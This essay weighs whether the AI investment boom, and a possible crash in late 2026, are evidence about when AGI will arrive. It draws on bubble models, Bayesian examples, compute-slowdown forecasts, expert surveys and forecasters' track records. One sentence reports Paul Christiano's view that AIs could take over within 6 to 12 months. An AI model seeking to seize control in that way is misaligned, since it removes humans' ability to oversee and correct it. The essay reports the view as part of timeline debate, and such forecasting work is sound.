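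OpenAI's revenue has added to the worry. At the end of November it was running at about $50 billion a year, nearly 20% below the company's target for the fourth quarter, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in The Brussels Times' *Wall Street ends in the red as tech stocks stumble* (2026). It had hardly changed in two months, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026). The leading AI companies' combined revenue has been tripling every year, which means growing about 20% every two months, so a company that was flat for two months would end up about 17% behind that pace. Although $50 billion a year is a lot of revenue, the shortfall is serious because OpenAI took on bills in the expectation of rapid growth.

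The opposing case is that companies can't build fast enough to meet demand. Google's cloud revenue doubled in a year, and Microsoft expects growth at Azure, its cloud business, to speed up slightly. Microsoft has yet to deliver $677 billion of services that business customers have signed contracts for, 73% more than a year earlier. Late deliveries kept its third-quarter spending to $45 billion instead of the planned $50 billion. *Bubble or Boom?* (Sterling, 2026) cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that American data centres will be 32 gigawatts short of power through 2028.

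A power shortage can hurt investors as much as weak demand does. Sterling describes internal Amazon emails from August in which employees expected about $5 billion of Nvidia equipment to arrive before Amazon could use it. Amazon says it is normal to keep hardware near building sites. But if such equipment loses a quarter of its value each year, $5 billion worth loses about $100 million each month it is in storage. Large order books are also reliable only if the customers can pay, and some of those customers are AI laboratories that must raise more money to do so.

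The evidence that demand is strong is better than the evidence that revenue from it will pay off the debts on time, so both sides could turn out to be right.

AI share prices have already collapsed in China, where the STAR50 index of AI and chip companies fell by 40% in less than four months, wiping out about $480 billion, according to The Straits Times' *In China, the AI bubble has already burst* (2026). The selling had no obvious trigger, though traders mentioned high prices, tax bills and the threat that the United States or other countries would ban Chinese equipment from their data centres. The index traded at nearly 250 times its companies' yearly earnings at its peak, and still at about 100 times after the crash. If the ratio and the price peaked together, earnings must have risen by about half while prices fell by 40%. Investors had been overpaying for companies whose profits were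 growing.

### How a bubble can leave real capital behind

Railways and fibre-optic cable showed that a technology can succeed while its investors lose money. *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"* (Caballero 2026, revised July) goes further, with a model in which investors' mistaken optimism can itself move the economy to a richer state it would not otherwise have reached.

Investors start by overestimating what AI equipment will earn:

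return they expect = true return + x

Here x is the size of their mistake. A positive x raises the price of existing equipment above the cost of building more, so companies build more. The new equipment does work that people used to do, and more of the economy's income goes to the owners of capital. Owners save more as they become richer, which eventually lowers the interest rate. At the lower rate, they are content to own a large stock of equipment even if its returns are modest.

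The economy can therefore settle in either of two states. In one, there is little AI equipment, and capital is too expensive to justify buying more. In the other, there is a lot of AI equipment, and its owners' savings keep capital cheap. A threshold separates the two states. If investors make no mistakes, an economy that starts with little equipment never crosses it, because the first investors would have to accept poor returns.

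Optimism can carry the economy across, but it fades as the returns disappoint:

x after t years = initial x ÷ (1 + h × t)

where h is how quickly investors learn at the start. Suppose they begin by overestimating returns by 6 percentage points and h is 0.5. The mistake shrinks to 3 points after two years and 2 points after four. Meanwhile, each addition to the stock of AI equipment reduces the optimism needed to keep the expansion going, until none is needed at the threshold. If the stock gets there first, share prices fall but the equipment stays. If optimism fades too soon, prices crash, companies stop replacing what wears out, and the economy goes back to where it began. Investors bear the losses, while workers' wages never fall below their starting level in either case.

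Caballero chose the model's numbers to illustrate the mechanism and did not fit them to the present boom, so nobody can use them to tell whether there is already enough equipment. A fall in share prices would not settle this, since overvalued shares would fall either way. A better sign would be whether companies kept replacing old chips afterwards. AI equipment needs replacing far more often than a railway embankment does. If it loses a quarter of its value each year and nobody replaces it, half the value is gone in about two and a half years, although buildings and power connections last longer.

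The richer state in Caballero's model does not involve AGI either. In the model, AI takes over workers' tasks only up to a fixed limit, and the technology never improves. The model shows how a bubble and a useful technology can exist together, but it has no bearing on when a much more capable technology will arrive.

### Which crashes would be evidence about AGI?

A crash is evidence that AGI is distant only if crashes are more likely when AGI is distant than when it is near. The cause therefore matters a great deal. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance of AGI within ten years. They also think there is a 30% chance that interest rates, politics or some other outside cause will end the boom, whether or not AGI is near. Finally, they think the chance that disappointing AI will end it is 5% if AGI is near and 25% if it is distant. Bayes' rule then gives these results:

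| What happens | Probability if AGI is near | Probability if AGI is distant | New estimate of AGI within ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash from an outside cause | 30% | 30% | 20% |
| Crash from disappointing AI | 5% | 25% | 5% |
| Crash from an unknown cause | 35% | 55% | 14% |
| No crash | 65% | 45% | 27% |

With these made-up numbers, news of a crash might move an estimate by 6 percentage points, and learning what caused the crash could then either reverse that change or more than double it. The numbers leave out any delay that the crash itself would cause.

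Most of the causes people gave for the fall in American AI shares in November 2026 were unrelated to what AI can do. The Nasdaq share index lost 10% in a week, its worst week since March 2020. NPR's *The AI boom had a really bad week* (2026) lists higher interest rates, the Democrats' victories in the midterm elections and the resignation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. The Federal Reserve had raised rates in September for the first time in over three years, which made borrowing for data centres more expensive. The Democrats had promised stricter regulation and slower construction.

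A crash caused by rising interest rates could be slight evidence for rapid AI progress if rates had risen because investors expected AI to speed up growth. More probably, technology companies' borrowing to fund the boom would have helped to push rates up. The Straits Times' *AI borrowing binge rattles US markets* (2026) reports that lenders are demanding higher returns from these companies, and that the companies' borrowing is raising interest rates generally.

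Trade restrictions could also reduce AI investment. American officials are moving towards a ban on some Chinese parts in data centres, and China plans its own limits on AI exports. Either could ruin a company without making its technology any worse. A blockade of Taiwan would do far more damage, because it would cut off TSMC's chips. It could stop data-centre construction within months and delay AGI by years, but it would not show that current methods were failing.

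Competition from cheap models could also cause a crash. If companies could download a model that did most of what they needed at a twentieth of the price, the leading laboratories might lose much of their revenue even as the use of AI kept growing. Investors would have lost money because abilities spread too quickly for anyone to charge much for them. The laboratories would have less reason to pay for the next model, but the crash would not be evidence that it would fail.

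A crash would be much stronger evidence against near-term AGI if it came after larger training runs had stopped producing better models. But anyone who follows tests of AI's abilities would probably have noticed this already, so the crash would be further evidence only if investors or managers had seen results that outsiders had not. For example, if a laboratory with plenty of money and chips cancelled its next big training run, that would be stronger evidence against near-term AGI than a bank's refusal to lend to a data-centre developer.

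Poor returns from using AI are harder to interpret. If companies gave AI agents whole jobs and then took the jobs back because the agents made too many mistakes, that would be direct evidence about how close AGI is. But returns can also be poor because companies have not yet reorganised around the technology, as happened with electricity in factories. During such a period, a laboratory could have AGI without its customers making much money from it.

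The market fall of 4 December had a little more to do with AI itself. The Nasdaq lost another 2.4% after the reports about OpenAI's revenue. AP's *Nvidia and other AI stocks drag down Wall Street* (2026) describes investors who doubted that AI would produce enough profit and productivity to justify the spending. Xinhua links OpenAI's flat revenue to a muted response to its latest model, GPT-6.2. Customers may have had little use for a more capable model, or they may only have preferred a competitor's. The second explanation seems at least as likely, since Google's cloud revenue has doubled in a year. The revenue figures alone are no reason to change an AGI forecast by much.

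### Should the boom have changed forecasts too?

Someone who would delay their AGI forecast after a crash should have brought it forward during the boom. This symmetry argument follows from Bayes' rule, which requires a person's present estimate to equal the average of the estimates they might hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. In the example above, a crash has a 51% chance and would lower the estimate to 14%, while no crash has a 49% chance and would raise it to 27%. The weighted average is 20%, the same as the present estimate.

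The two changes need not be the same size, though. Suppose a crash has a 10% chance of happening this year and would cut the estimate from 20% to 11%. A year without a crash should then raise it by only one point, to 21%. Someone can therefore consistently revise their estimate a lot after a crash and only a little after each year of the boom, but they can't treat the boom as worthless evidence and then cite its end as strong evidence. Similarly, someone who counted every new data centre as evidence that AGI is near can't attribute every cancelled one to interest rates.

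A common reply is that a lack of investment would be strong evidence against near-term AGI, but that its presence is only weak evidence for it. Chess is a similar case. A machine with general intelligence should be able to play chess, so if computers had still been unable to play it well in the 1990s, that would have been a good reason to think AGI was far away. But when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, it was only weak evidence that AGI was close, because a much narrower machine could also play chess well.

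The reply works for a world in which hardly anyone invests in AI, but it is much less useful for a crash, in which investment would fall without disappearing. If the five largest American spenders cut their capital spending by 70% from about $800 billion, they would still spend $240 billion a year, roughly what they spent in 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning model. The 44% fall in corporate AI investment between 2021 and 2023 did not prevent the release of ChatGPT or GPT-4.

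### How much would less money slow progress?

A crash could delay AGI by slowing the growth of compute, even if the crash itself is no evidence about AGI. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates this effect using METR's time horizons. An AI agent's time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the agent completes at a stated success rate. Between 2019 and 2025, the 50% time horizon for software tasks doubled about every seven months, while the compute used for research and training also grew at a steady rate.

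Whitfill and colleagues assume that the time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the quality of the algorithms. They also assume that algorithms improve through experiments, that the amount of compute limits how many experiments researchers can run, and that improvements become harder to find. If compute for experiments grows at a steady rate, algorithmic progress then settles at a rate proportional to it. Both sources of progress therefore depend on compute:

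growth rate of time horizon = c × growth rate of compute

where c is a constant that they estimate from past data. If compute grew half as fast, the time horizon would take 14 months to double instead of seven. Growth rates compound, so half of fourfold growth a year is twofold growth, because two years of doubling equal one year of quadrupling.

Whitfill and colleagues tested part of this on two families of models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The models in each family use the same methods but different amounts of training compute. The time horizon rose with compute at a similar rate in both families, roughly as the theory predicts, although the gains seemed to level off a little for the largest models. They do not consider the test decisive because it covered only two families.

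They based their forecast on OpenAI's 2025 projections of its own spending on compute, in which growth slows from about 2028. AI would then reach a 50% success rate on month-long software tasks in 2033, instead of 2029 if the old trend continued. An 80% success rate would come seven years later than the trend suggests. Harder goals are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them has to happen after the slowdown begins. If the levelling off in the largest models is real, the delays would be longer still, and a 50% success rate on week-long tasks would come seven years late instead of two.

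The model deliberately excludes a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve their own algorithms faster and faster without more compute. Whitfill and colleagues say their forecast holds only until that happens, if it does. When they add human researchers to the model, halving the growth of compute still slows the time horizon's growth by about 45%, compared with 50% without them.

Time horizons measured so far can test the trend that both forecasts share, but not the predicted delay, because the two forecasts barely differ before 2028. If the 50% time horizon doubles every seven months and reaches one month (167 working hours) during 2029, it should be between about 5 and 14 hours in December 2026. A much higher figure would suggest that each increase in compute now adds more ability than it did before 2025. Epoch AI's broader index has risen faster since the first reasoning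 models, which gives some reason to expect this, although part of that gain came from a rapid expansion of reinforcement learning that laboratories cannot repeat.

The same formula gives a rough estimate of how much a crash would slow progress. Genewein and colleagues estimate that compute grows 3.75-fold a year, 2.5-fold from larger budgets and 1.5-fold from better hardware. If a crash froze budgets, compute would grow only 1.5-fold a year, and the time horizon would double about every 23 months instead of every seven. Going from tasks that take a working day to tasks that take a month would then require more than eight years instead of about two and a half.

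The formula works less well if compute actually shrinks. Taken literally, it would predict that time horizons get shorter, but trained models and researchers' knowledge would survive a crash. Progress would more likely slow to whatever laboratories could achieve with the machines they already had.

Several things would limit how much a fall in investment slowed AI progress. Data centres take about two years to build, and companies have already signed contracts for many of them, so compute would probably keep growing for a while after investment fell. Bankrupt owners would have to sell or rent out their chips cheaply. Laboratories also use only a small part of the world's AI compute to develop better models, so new computing power could fall sharply without research shrinking by as much.

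Which companies ran out of money would also matter. Google can pay for DeepMind's research from its profits, while OpenAI depends on outside investors and its revenue is already below target. The 2033 forecast is based on OpenAI's projections, so if OpenAI can't raise the money to meet them, its slowdown could begin before 2028. Google or Anthropic might then hire its researchers and rent its unused data centres, in which case the whole field would lose less than OpenAI did.

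## Do expert forecasts follow the money or AI's measured abilities?

In surveys and published timelines since 2012, experts' predicted dates for AGI changed most after new models or new measurements of what AI could do. The dates hardly moved during years of growing investment. This doesn't fit well with the idea that experts treated investment as strong evidence about AGI, because their dates should then have moved closer as investment rose and further away when it fell.

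### Surveys of researchers since 2012

In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 dated predictions of human-level AI, some from as early as the 1950s. More than a third put it 15 to 25 years away, regardless of the decade in which they were made. Experts' predictions were much like those of non-experts, and recent predictions were much like older ones that had already failed. Someone who always expects AGI in about 20 years isn't responding to evidence, whether about investment or AI's measured abilities.

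*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a survey from 2012 and 2013 on when machines could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median respondent gave a 50% chance of such machines by 2040–2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. The Expert Survey on Progress in AI, a larger survey run since 2016, collects forecasts from researchers who have published at leading AI conferences. It uses a harder target, machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people.

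| Survey | Date for a 50% chance | Years ahead | Corporate AI investment, $ billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 2040–2050 | about 27–37 | 14.6 (2013) |
| Expert Survey, 2016 | 2061 | 45 | 33.8 |
| Expert Survey, 2022 | 2060 | 38 | 253.3 |
| Expert Survey, 2023 | 2047 | 24 | 201.0 |

Investment grew more than sevenfold between 2016 and 2022, but the date experts forecast for artificial general intelligence moved by only one year. Over the next year, investment fell by a fifth and the five big technology firms' capital spending was roughly flat, but the forecast date moved 13 years closer. ChatGPT and GPT-4 both came out between the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

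This is the clearest case of money and forecasts moving in opposite directions, but it is only one case. Some respondents may have been impressed by Microsoft's large investment in OpenAI in early 2023 without knowing that total investment was falling. The people surveyed also changed. The 2022 survey had 738 participants from two conferences, while the 2023 survey had 2,778 from six publication venues.

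The dates also depend on how analysts combine the answers. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains that analysts first fit a probability curve to each person's few answers and then merge the curves. Both steps require judgement. Suppose four researchers are sure AGI will arrive before 2035 and six are sure it will arrive after 2100. Averaging their probabilities gives a 40% chance by 2035, while taking the median gives 0%. A single date can also hide a wide range of possible dates. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reports that the 2023 survey's combined answers gave a 25% chance by the early 2030s.

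Newer surveys cover nearer and more specific events, so their forecasts can be checked sooner. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports forecasts from LEAP, a panel of experts who are surveyed repeatedly. The median forecasts were that AI would assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, about four times the level at the time, and that it had a 60% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics by 2040. Less than a year later, OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of these problems, which concerns the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. Most of the panel's forecasts implied much less progress than the heads of AI laboratories were predicting.

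LEAP asked experts what share of the panel would choose "rapid" as the best description of AI progress when 2030 came. In the "rapid" scenario, AI outperforms any human software engineer and develops new cancer treatments. The average expert's answer was 23%. *Introducing LEAP* described this widely quoted result as a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030, which is a different measure, and the organisers later corrected the description.

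Metaculus forecasts need similar care, because people often quote "the Metaculus date for AGI" without naming the question. In October 2026, the median forecast was November 2030 for the question "When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?" To count, a single system must pass a long conversation test against expert judges, do well on tests of knowledge and programming, and assemble a complicated model car. A similar question about a "weakly general" system, which requires no robotics, has a median of September 2027. The newsletter *AGI Timelines* gave 2031 as the median for Metaculus's "flagship AGI question" in February 2026, while another summary from the same month gave 2033.

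Sarma and colleagues report that forecasts for both kinds of system fell from about 50 years ahead to about five by 2025, which breaks the pattern Armstrong and Sotala found. Researchers in the 2023 survey still put AGI 24 years ahead, just inside the traditional range.

### Why did forecasters change their dates?

Surveys rarely record why people change their minds, but some forecasters publish their reasons. The AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, has published the most detailed account. Its scenario *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), described AI taking over AI research during 2027. When they published it, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years. The group chose 2027 because they thought it was the most likely single year, although their median dates were somewhat later.

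Several forecasters moved towards later dates during the rest of 2025. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt wrote that he had thought AI might by then complete eight-hour software tasks half the time, but GPT-5 managed tasks of a little over two hours. The length of the tasks AI could complete was doubling about every 135 days, compared with about 210 days historically, so progress was faster than before but without a sudden jump. In December, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had. Much of the change came from a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up AI research before coding was fully automated.

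Then the dates moved closer again. In April 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* reported that Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for full automation of coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 because of new models and METR's measurements. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead moved their dates slightly closer in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) after adding two new kinds of evidence: how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies, and how much revenue the companies earn. In November, the group made its largest revision, mainly because of METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic was improving its AI.

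The big technology firms increased their capital spending throughout these months, by 69% in 2025 and by roughly another 100% in their plans for 2026. Steady growth in spending can't explain why forecasts moved later in 2025 and earlier in 2026, but new evidence about AI's abilities can.

Investment still affects these forecasts, because the group's model projects how much compute the laboratories will have. Revenue, unlike investment, comes from customers paying for work that AI has already done. The group did not cite the judgment of large investors as a reason for its revisions.

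Other people revised their forecasts in November too. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, mainly because of AI's results in mathematics. According to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano expects very rapid progress soon and thinks AIs could take over within 6 to 12 months. *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026) reports that the forecasting group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028.

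Sarma and colleagues argue that the shift towards earlier dates is a stronger signal because different forecasting methods show it. But Mowshowitz describes many of the November revisions as responses to the same METR report, which contained an estimate about one company. If METR overestimated the speed-up, many of the revised forecasts could be too early for the same reason.

### When AI does much of the research

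METR's estimate mattered so much because many forecasters expect progress to speed up sharply once AI does much of AI research. AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* divides this process into milestones. A "superhuman coder" can do the job of the best human programmer in AI research, but faster, and cheaply enough to run many copies. A "superhuman AI researcher" can do the whole research job, including choosing experiments and interpreting results. Each milestone would make the next easier to reach.

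Whether this leads to an explosion depends on whether AI speeds up research faster than new ideas become harder to find. Suppose that doubling the efficiency of AI software takes a year now. Ten doublings would take ten years if each took a year, about four and a half years if each took 20% less time than the one before, and 26 years if each took 20% longer. Genewein and colleagues think practical limits would probably slow an explosion long before growth became infinite, as it does in the simplest equations, but that nobody knows where those limits begin to matter.

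METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues convert this into a 1.7-fold speed-up caused by AI. (On a logarithmic scale, 80% of a doubling is a factor of about 1.74.) In August, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

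Making overall AI progress 1.7 times as fast is more impressive than making each researcher 1.7 times as productive, because part of that progress comes from buying more and better chips. On Genewein and colleagues' figures, algorithms account for about 45% of the growth in effective compute. If AI sped up only algorithmic progress, it would have to make that progress about 2.6 times as fast to make overall progress 1.7 times as fast.

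METR was far from certain, however, and would not have been surprised by any overall speed-up between 1.3 and 3 times. By the same conversion, AI alone would be speeding up progress by a factor of between 1.2 and 2.4. At the low end, AI would be a helpful research tool, with no clear sign of an approaching explosion.

Lifland and colleagues used several methods to estimate when a superhuman AI researcher will arrive. They date its arrival to the point when a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without AI.

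| Method | Predicted date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent rate of progress in research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend researchers' own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Use only the runs of their full model that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

All of them now think this milestone will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow AI down. In August, Kokotajlo expected it soonest, and even he gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The methods agree fairly well, but three of them extend a recent trend in a straight line or a simple curve, and the fourth assumes METR's estimate of the speed-up is right.

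OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) measures this more directly at another company. In October, OpenAI's agents completed an estimated 46% of the research tasks staff gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users.

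If the odds of success kept growing at the same rate, the agents would complete about 71% of these tasks in May 2027 and 87% at the end of that year. But these tasks take a person only a few hours, and a research programme also requires someone to decide which of many possible projects is worth several months of work. The 46% figure also depends on which tasks staff hand over. It is too high for research as a whole if they hand over only the work that suits AI. If they have begun to hand over harder work, the agents have improved more since March than the figures suggest.

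Sarma and colleagues suggest that forecasters who expect a long wait should reconsider once AI substantially automates more than half of AI research. OpenAI's 46% covers only short tasks, so it does not yet measure that. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, so outsiders should be able to tell within about 16 months whether it is on schedule.

### Who still expects a longer wait?

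In a debate that Patel published on 27 November 2026, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040. These forecasts put Erdil among the sceptics in late 2026, but the researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a much later date, 2116, for the full automation of labour. Erdil's date also allows for AGI to arrive earlier, since companies could take years to automate every job after the technology exists.

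In a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, published in March 2025, about three-quarters of nearly 500 respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Yann LeCun said in March 2024 that human-level AI would take at least a decade and probably much longer. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in October 2025 that AGI was about a decade away.

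Some doubters have changed their emphasis, so the date of a forecast matters. In November 2025 Ilya Sutskever, who helped build AlexNet and later co-founded OpenAI, said that the age of simply scaling up was over and that AI able to learn as well as people was 5 to 20 years away. In July 2026 he signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by 1,386 employees of AI companies, and added a comment about "the coming intelligence explosion". The two views are compatible if researchers have found new methods or are about to, but they suggest different levels of urgency.

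Some of the evidence sceptics used is also out of date. In 2025 they often pointed to ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles that people can solve but on which OpenAI's o3 scored 3%. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8%, according to ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test.

Better scores do not show whether scaling is enough, partly because the meaning of "current methods" keeps changing. Someone who said in 2023 that larger pretraining runs would not produce good reasoning could claim to have been right, since laboratories also needed reinforcement learning. But they would have been wrong to conclude that good reasoning was decades away, because OpenAI released o1 the following year. Doubt about scaling is a reason to expect AGI later only if there is also reason to think the missing ideas will take a long time to find.

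In 2025 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis argued that nobody should use METR's time horizons to predict what future AI will be able to do. How long a task takes a person can be a poor guide to how hard it is for a machine, and the measured horizon depends on which tasks METR chooses. These are good reasons not to translate a time horizon into a date for AGI, but weaker reasons to doubt that AI has been improving quickly, because tests built in quite different ways also show fast improvement.

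### Who predicted the last 18 months best?

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts from several groups with what happened over the 18 months to October 2026. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated AI progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but were still too slow. The heads of AI companies were usually too optimistic, though only slightly. These are some of the forecasts Todd checked:

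| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score (hard programming problems) | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software tasks that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
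| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| OpenAI and Anthropic's combined yearly revenue | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | AI researchers in December 2024: about 2054 | September 2026 |

The time-horizon result is also relevant to the forecast of a compute slowdown. METR's 80% horizons have typically been about a fifth as long as its 50% horizons. An 80% horizon of three hours therefore suggests a 50% horizon of about 15 hours in April, already above the range that the older trend implied for December.

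Todd's own errors show why even well-informed people underestimated the pace of progress. In early 2025, nobody knew whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so Todd often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd also misread low test scores. When progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, going from 2% to 4% takes as long as going from 10% to 20%, so a model with a very low score may be only a few doublings from a high one.

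The forecasts were most wrong about the mathematics result. The researchers' median date was about 28 years too late, and Todd had given AI only a 7% chance of achieving it by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted it in July 2025, and Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". Earlier generations of AI experts expected progress too soon, so expertise has not prevented large errors in either direction.

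The company leaders' record looks much worse on another list. The AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that tracks prominent predictions, had settled five by September 2026. It counted only one as correct, the prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The misses included Dario Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any person by the end of 2025, and Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce.

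The two records mostly differ in how they treat lateness. Todd suggests that someone would have done well by expecting in six to 18 months what the leaders expected in six. On a list that marks each prediction right or wrong at its deadline, a delay of a few months counts as a complete failure. Five predictions are also too few to show much about the leaders in general, and these were chosen because they were prominent.

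Todd's comparison is weak evidence that forecasters should trust the people spending the money. It covers 18 months in which AI improved unusually fast, and in such a period the most optimistic group looks best whether or not it has special knowledge. The heads of the self-driving car companies also had large budgets and saw internal test results, but they would have looked foolish in a similar comparison for 2016 to 2021. Todd's comparison would be better evidence of special knowledge if the company leaders had also predicted a slowdown correctly.

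Forecasters who spent almost nothing on AI did well too. Lifland and colleagues estimate that events have moved 70–90% as fast as in *AI 2027*, which makes that scenario one of the most accurate forecasts of the period. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), their first comparison, had put the figure at about 65%. The scenario even underestimated revenue, with the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was actually earning around $65 billion. Its writers relied on trends, war games and experience of working at OpenAI, so good knowledge of the technology was evidently enough to forecast well without a large stake in it.

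Amazon and Microsoft plan more capital expenditure than any AI laboratory, but they say much less about when AGI will arrive. So even if the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have a good record of predictions, that doesn't show that Amazon's budget is based on an accurate forecast.

Forecasters did better on the questions closest to the economic side of AGI. Most correctly expected little effect on GDP or employment by now. The company leaders' boldest predictions have not yet been settled. Anthropic predicted in 2025 that "powerful AI", comparable to Nobel Prize winners in most fields, would arrive by late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gave that prediction about a 6% chance. The estimate came before METR's report, but the prediction now has only a few months left to come true.

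### Does spending add anything to direct measurements?

People dress for the weather, so seeing them in coats is evidence that it is cold. But someone who has already read a thermometer learns nothing more about the temperature from the coats, unless the people outside know something that the thermometer does not measure. Statisticians say that the reading "screens off" the coats.

The same argument applies to AI spending. Suppose companies decide how much to spend by looking at how capable AI already is. Their spending then tells an outsider something about AI's abilities, but outsiders can now look at those abilities for themselves. In symbols, measured ability screens off spending if

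P(AGI soon | measured ability and spending) = P(AGI soon | measured ability)

A made-up example shows how large the difference can be. Someone starts with a 20% chance of AGI within ten years. They think there is an 80% chance that AI would now be doing well on tests if AGI is near, and a 30% chance if it is not. Companies have a 90% chance of starting a boom when AI does well on tests and a 20% chance when it does badly. The companies have no other information about AGI.

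| What the person learns | New estimate of AGI within ten years |
|---|---|
| There is a boom | 32% |
| AI does well on tests | 40% |
| AI does well on tests, and there is a boom | 40% |

In this example, the boom alone is evidence, with a likelihood ratio of about 1.9, but it adds nothing once the test results are known.

The argument has important exceptions. The people spending the money may know something unpublished, and their spending may fund the next advance. Published tests may also measure ability badly, in which case other evidence would add more.

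### What the spenders know first

Laboratories test their models for weeks or months before releasing them, so their partners can know about an advance before the public does. When Microsoft agreed to invest more in OpenAI in January 2023, GPT-4 had been finished for months but was still secret, and Microsoft was already building it into its search engine, Bing. An outsider who knew only ChatGPT could reasonably have taken the deal as a sign that something better was coming.

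GPT-4 became public two months later, and after that the deal added little information. A two-month lead is valuable for predicting next quarter's models, but it is short compared with the ten years or more that many AGI forecasts cover, or with the time it takes to build a data centre. A company that ordered a data centre in 2024 could not have based the decision on models trained in 2026.

In the example above, suppose that, given good test results, private information leads companies to start a boom with 95% probability if AGI is near and 85% if it is not. Learning about the boom then raises the estimated probability that AGI is near from 40% to about 43%. To justify a much larger change, someone would have to believe that companies without encouraging private results would usually have stayed out of the boom.

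The November revisions test whether forecasters can infer AI progress from spending. By August 2026, the big technology firms' plans to spend more than $700 billion that year were public. Lifland and colleagues still gave less than a 4% chance of the speed-up that METR reported in November. So at least one laboratory had important unpublished information, as the argument for watching investors assumes, but well-informed forecasters could not work it out from the spending and learned it when METR estimated the speed-up directly.

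OpenAI's figures on research tasks are similar. An outsider could have guessed from OpenAI's budget that it was using AI heavily for research, but not that its agents failed at three-quarters of one kind of task and succeeded at almost four-fifths of another. Outsiders now have less to learn from budgets because some of this information is public. Budgets would become more useful again if the laboratories stopped publishing it or shut out evaluators such as METR.

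Employees can also share what they know without spending anything. The *Pacing the Frontier* statement says that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. The signatories asked the US government to support work on ways to slow it down, a request that would make little sense as marketing. The statement is therefore more specific evidence of what insiders believe than a chip order is, but it doesn't show that they are right.

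### The gap between tests and real work

The screening-off argument is weaker if published tests measure ability poorly, and there is good evidence that they miss something. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own research and graded the results by hand. On every task, all six models fell short of the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. They tended to reuse existing ideas, stay with their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

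OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 score about the same on Epoch AI's index of test results. On Epoch AI's real tasks, Claude averaged 82% of the standard and GPT-6.2 averaged 65%. A forecaster who relied on the index would have missed a large difference in how useful the two models were for this kind of work. The tasks are only a small sample of the world's jobs, but they are closer than exam questions to what AGI must do.

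Capital spending can't fill this gap, because it doesn't measure which model does better work. Customers' spending might, because customers see how AI performs on their own tasks and many of them can switch to another supplier. OpenAI's flat revenue in the autumn of 2026 fits Epoch AI's result. Price, marketing and habit also affect revenue, so it is only a rough measure of usefulness. Still, its link to usefulness is one reason to give revenue some weight in a forecast, as Lifland and colleagues do, and that reason does not apply to companies' spending on chips.

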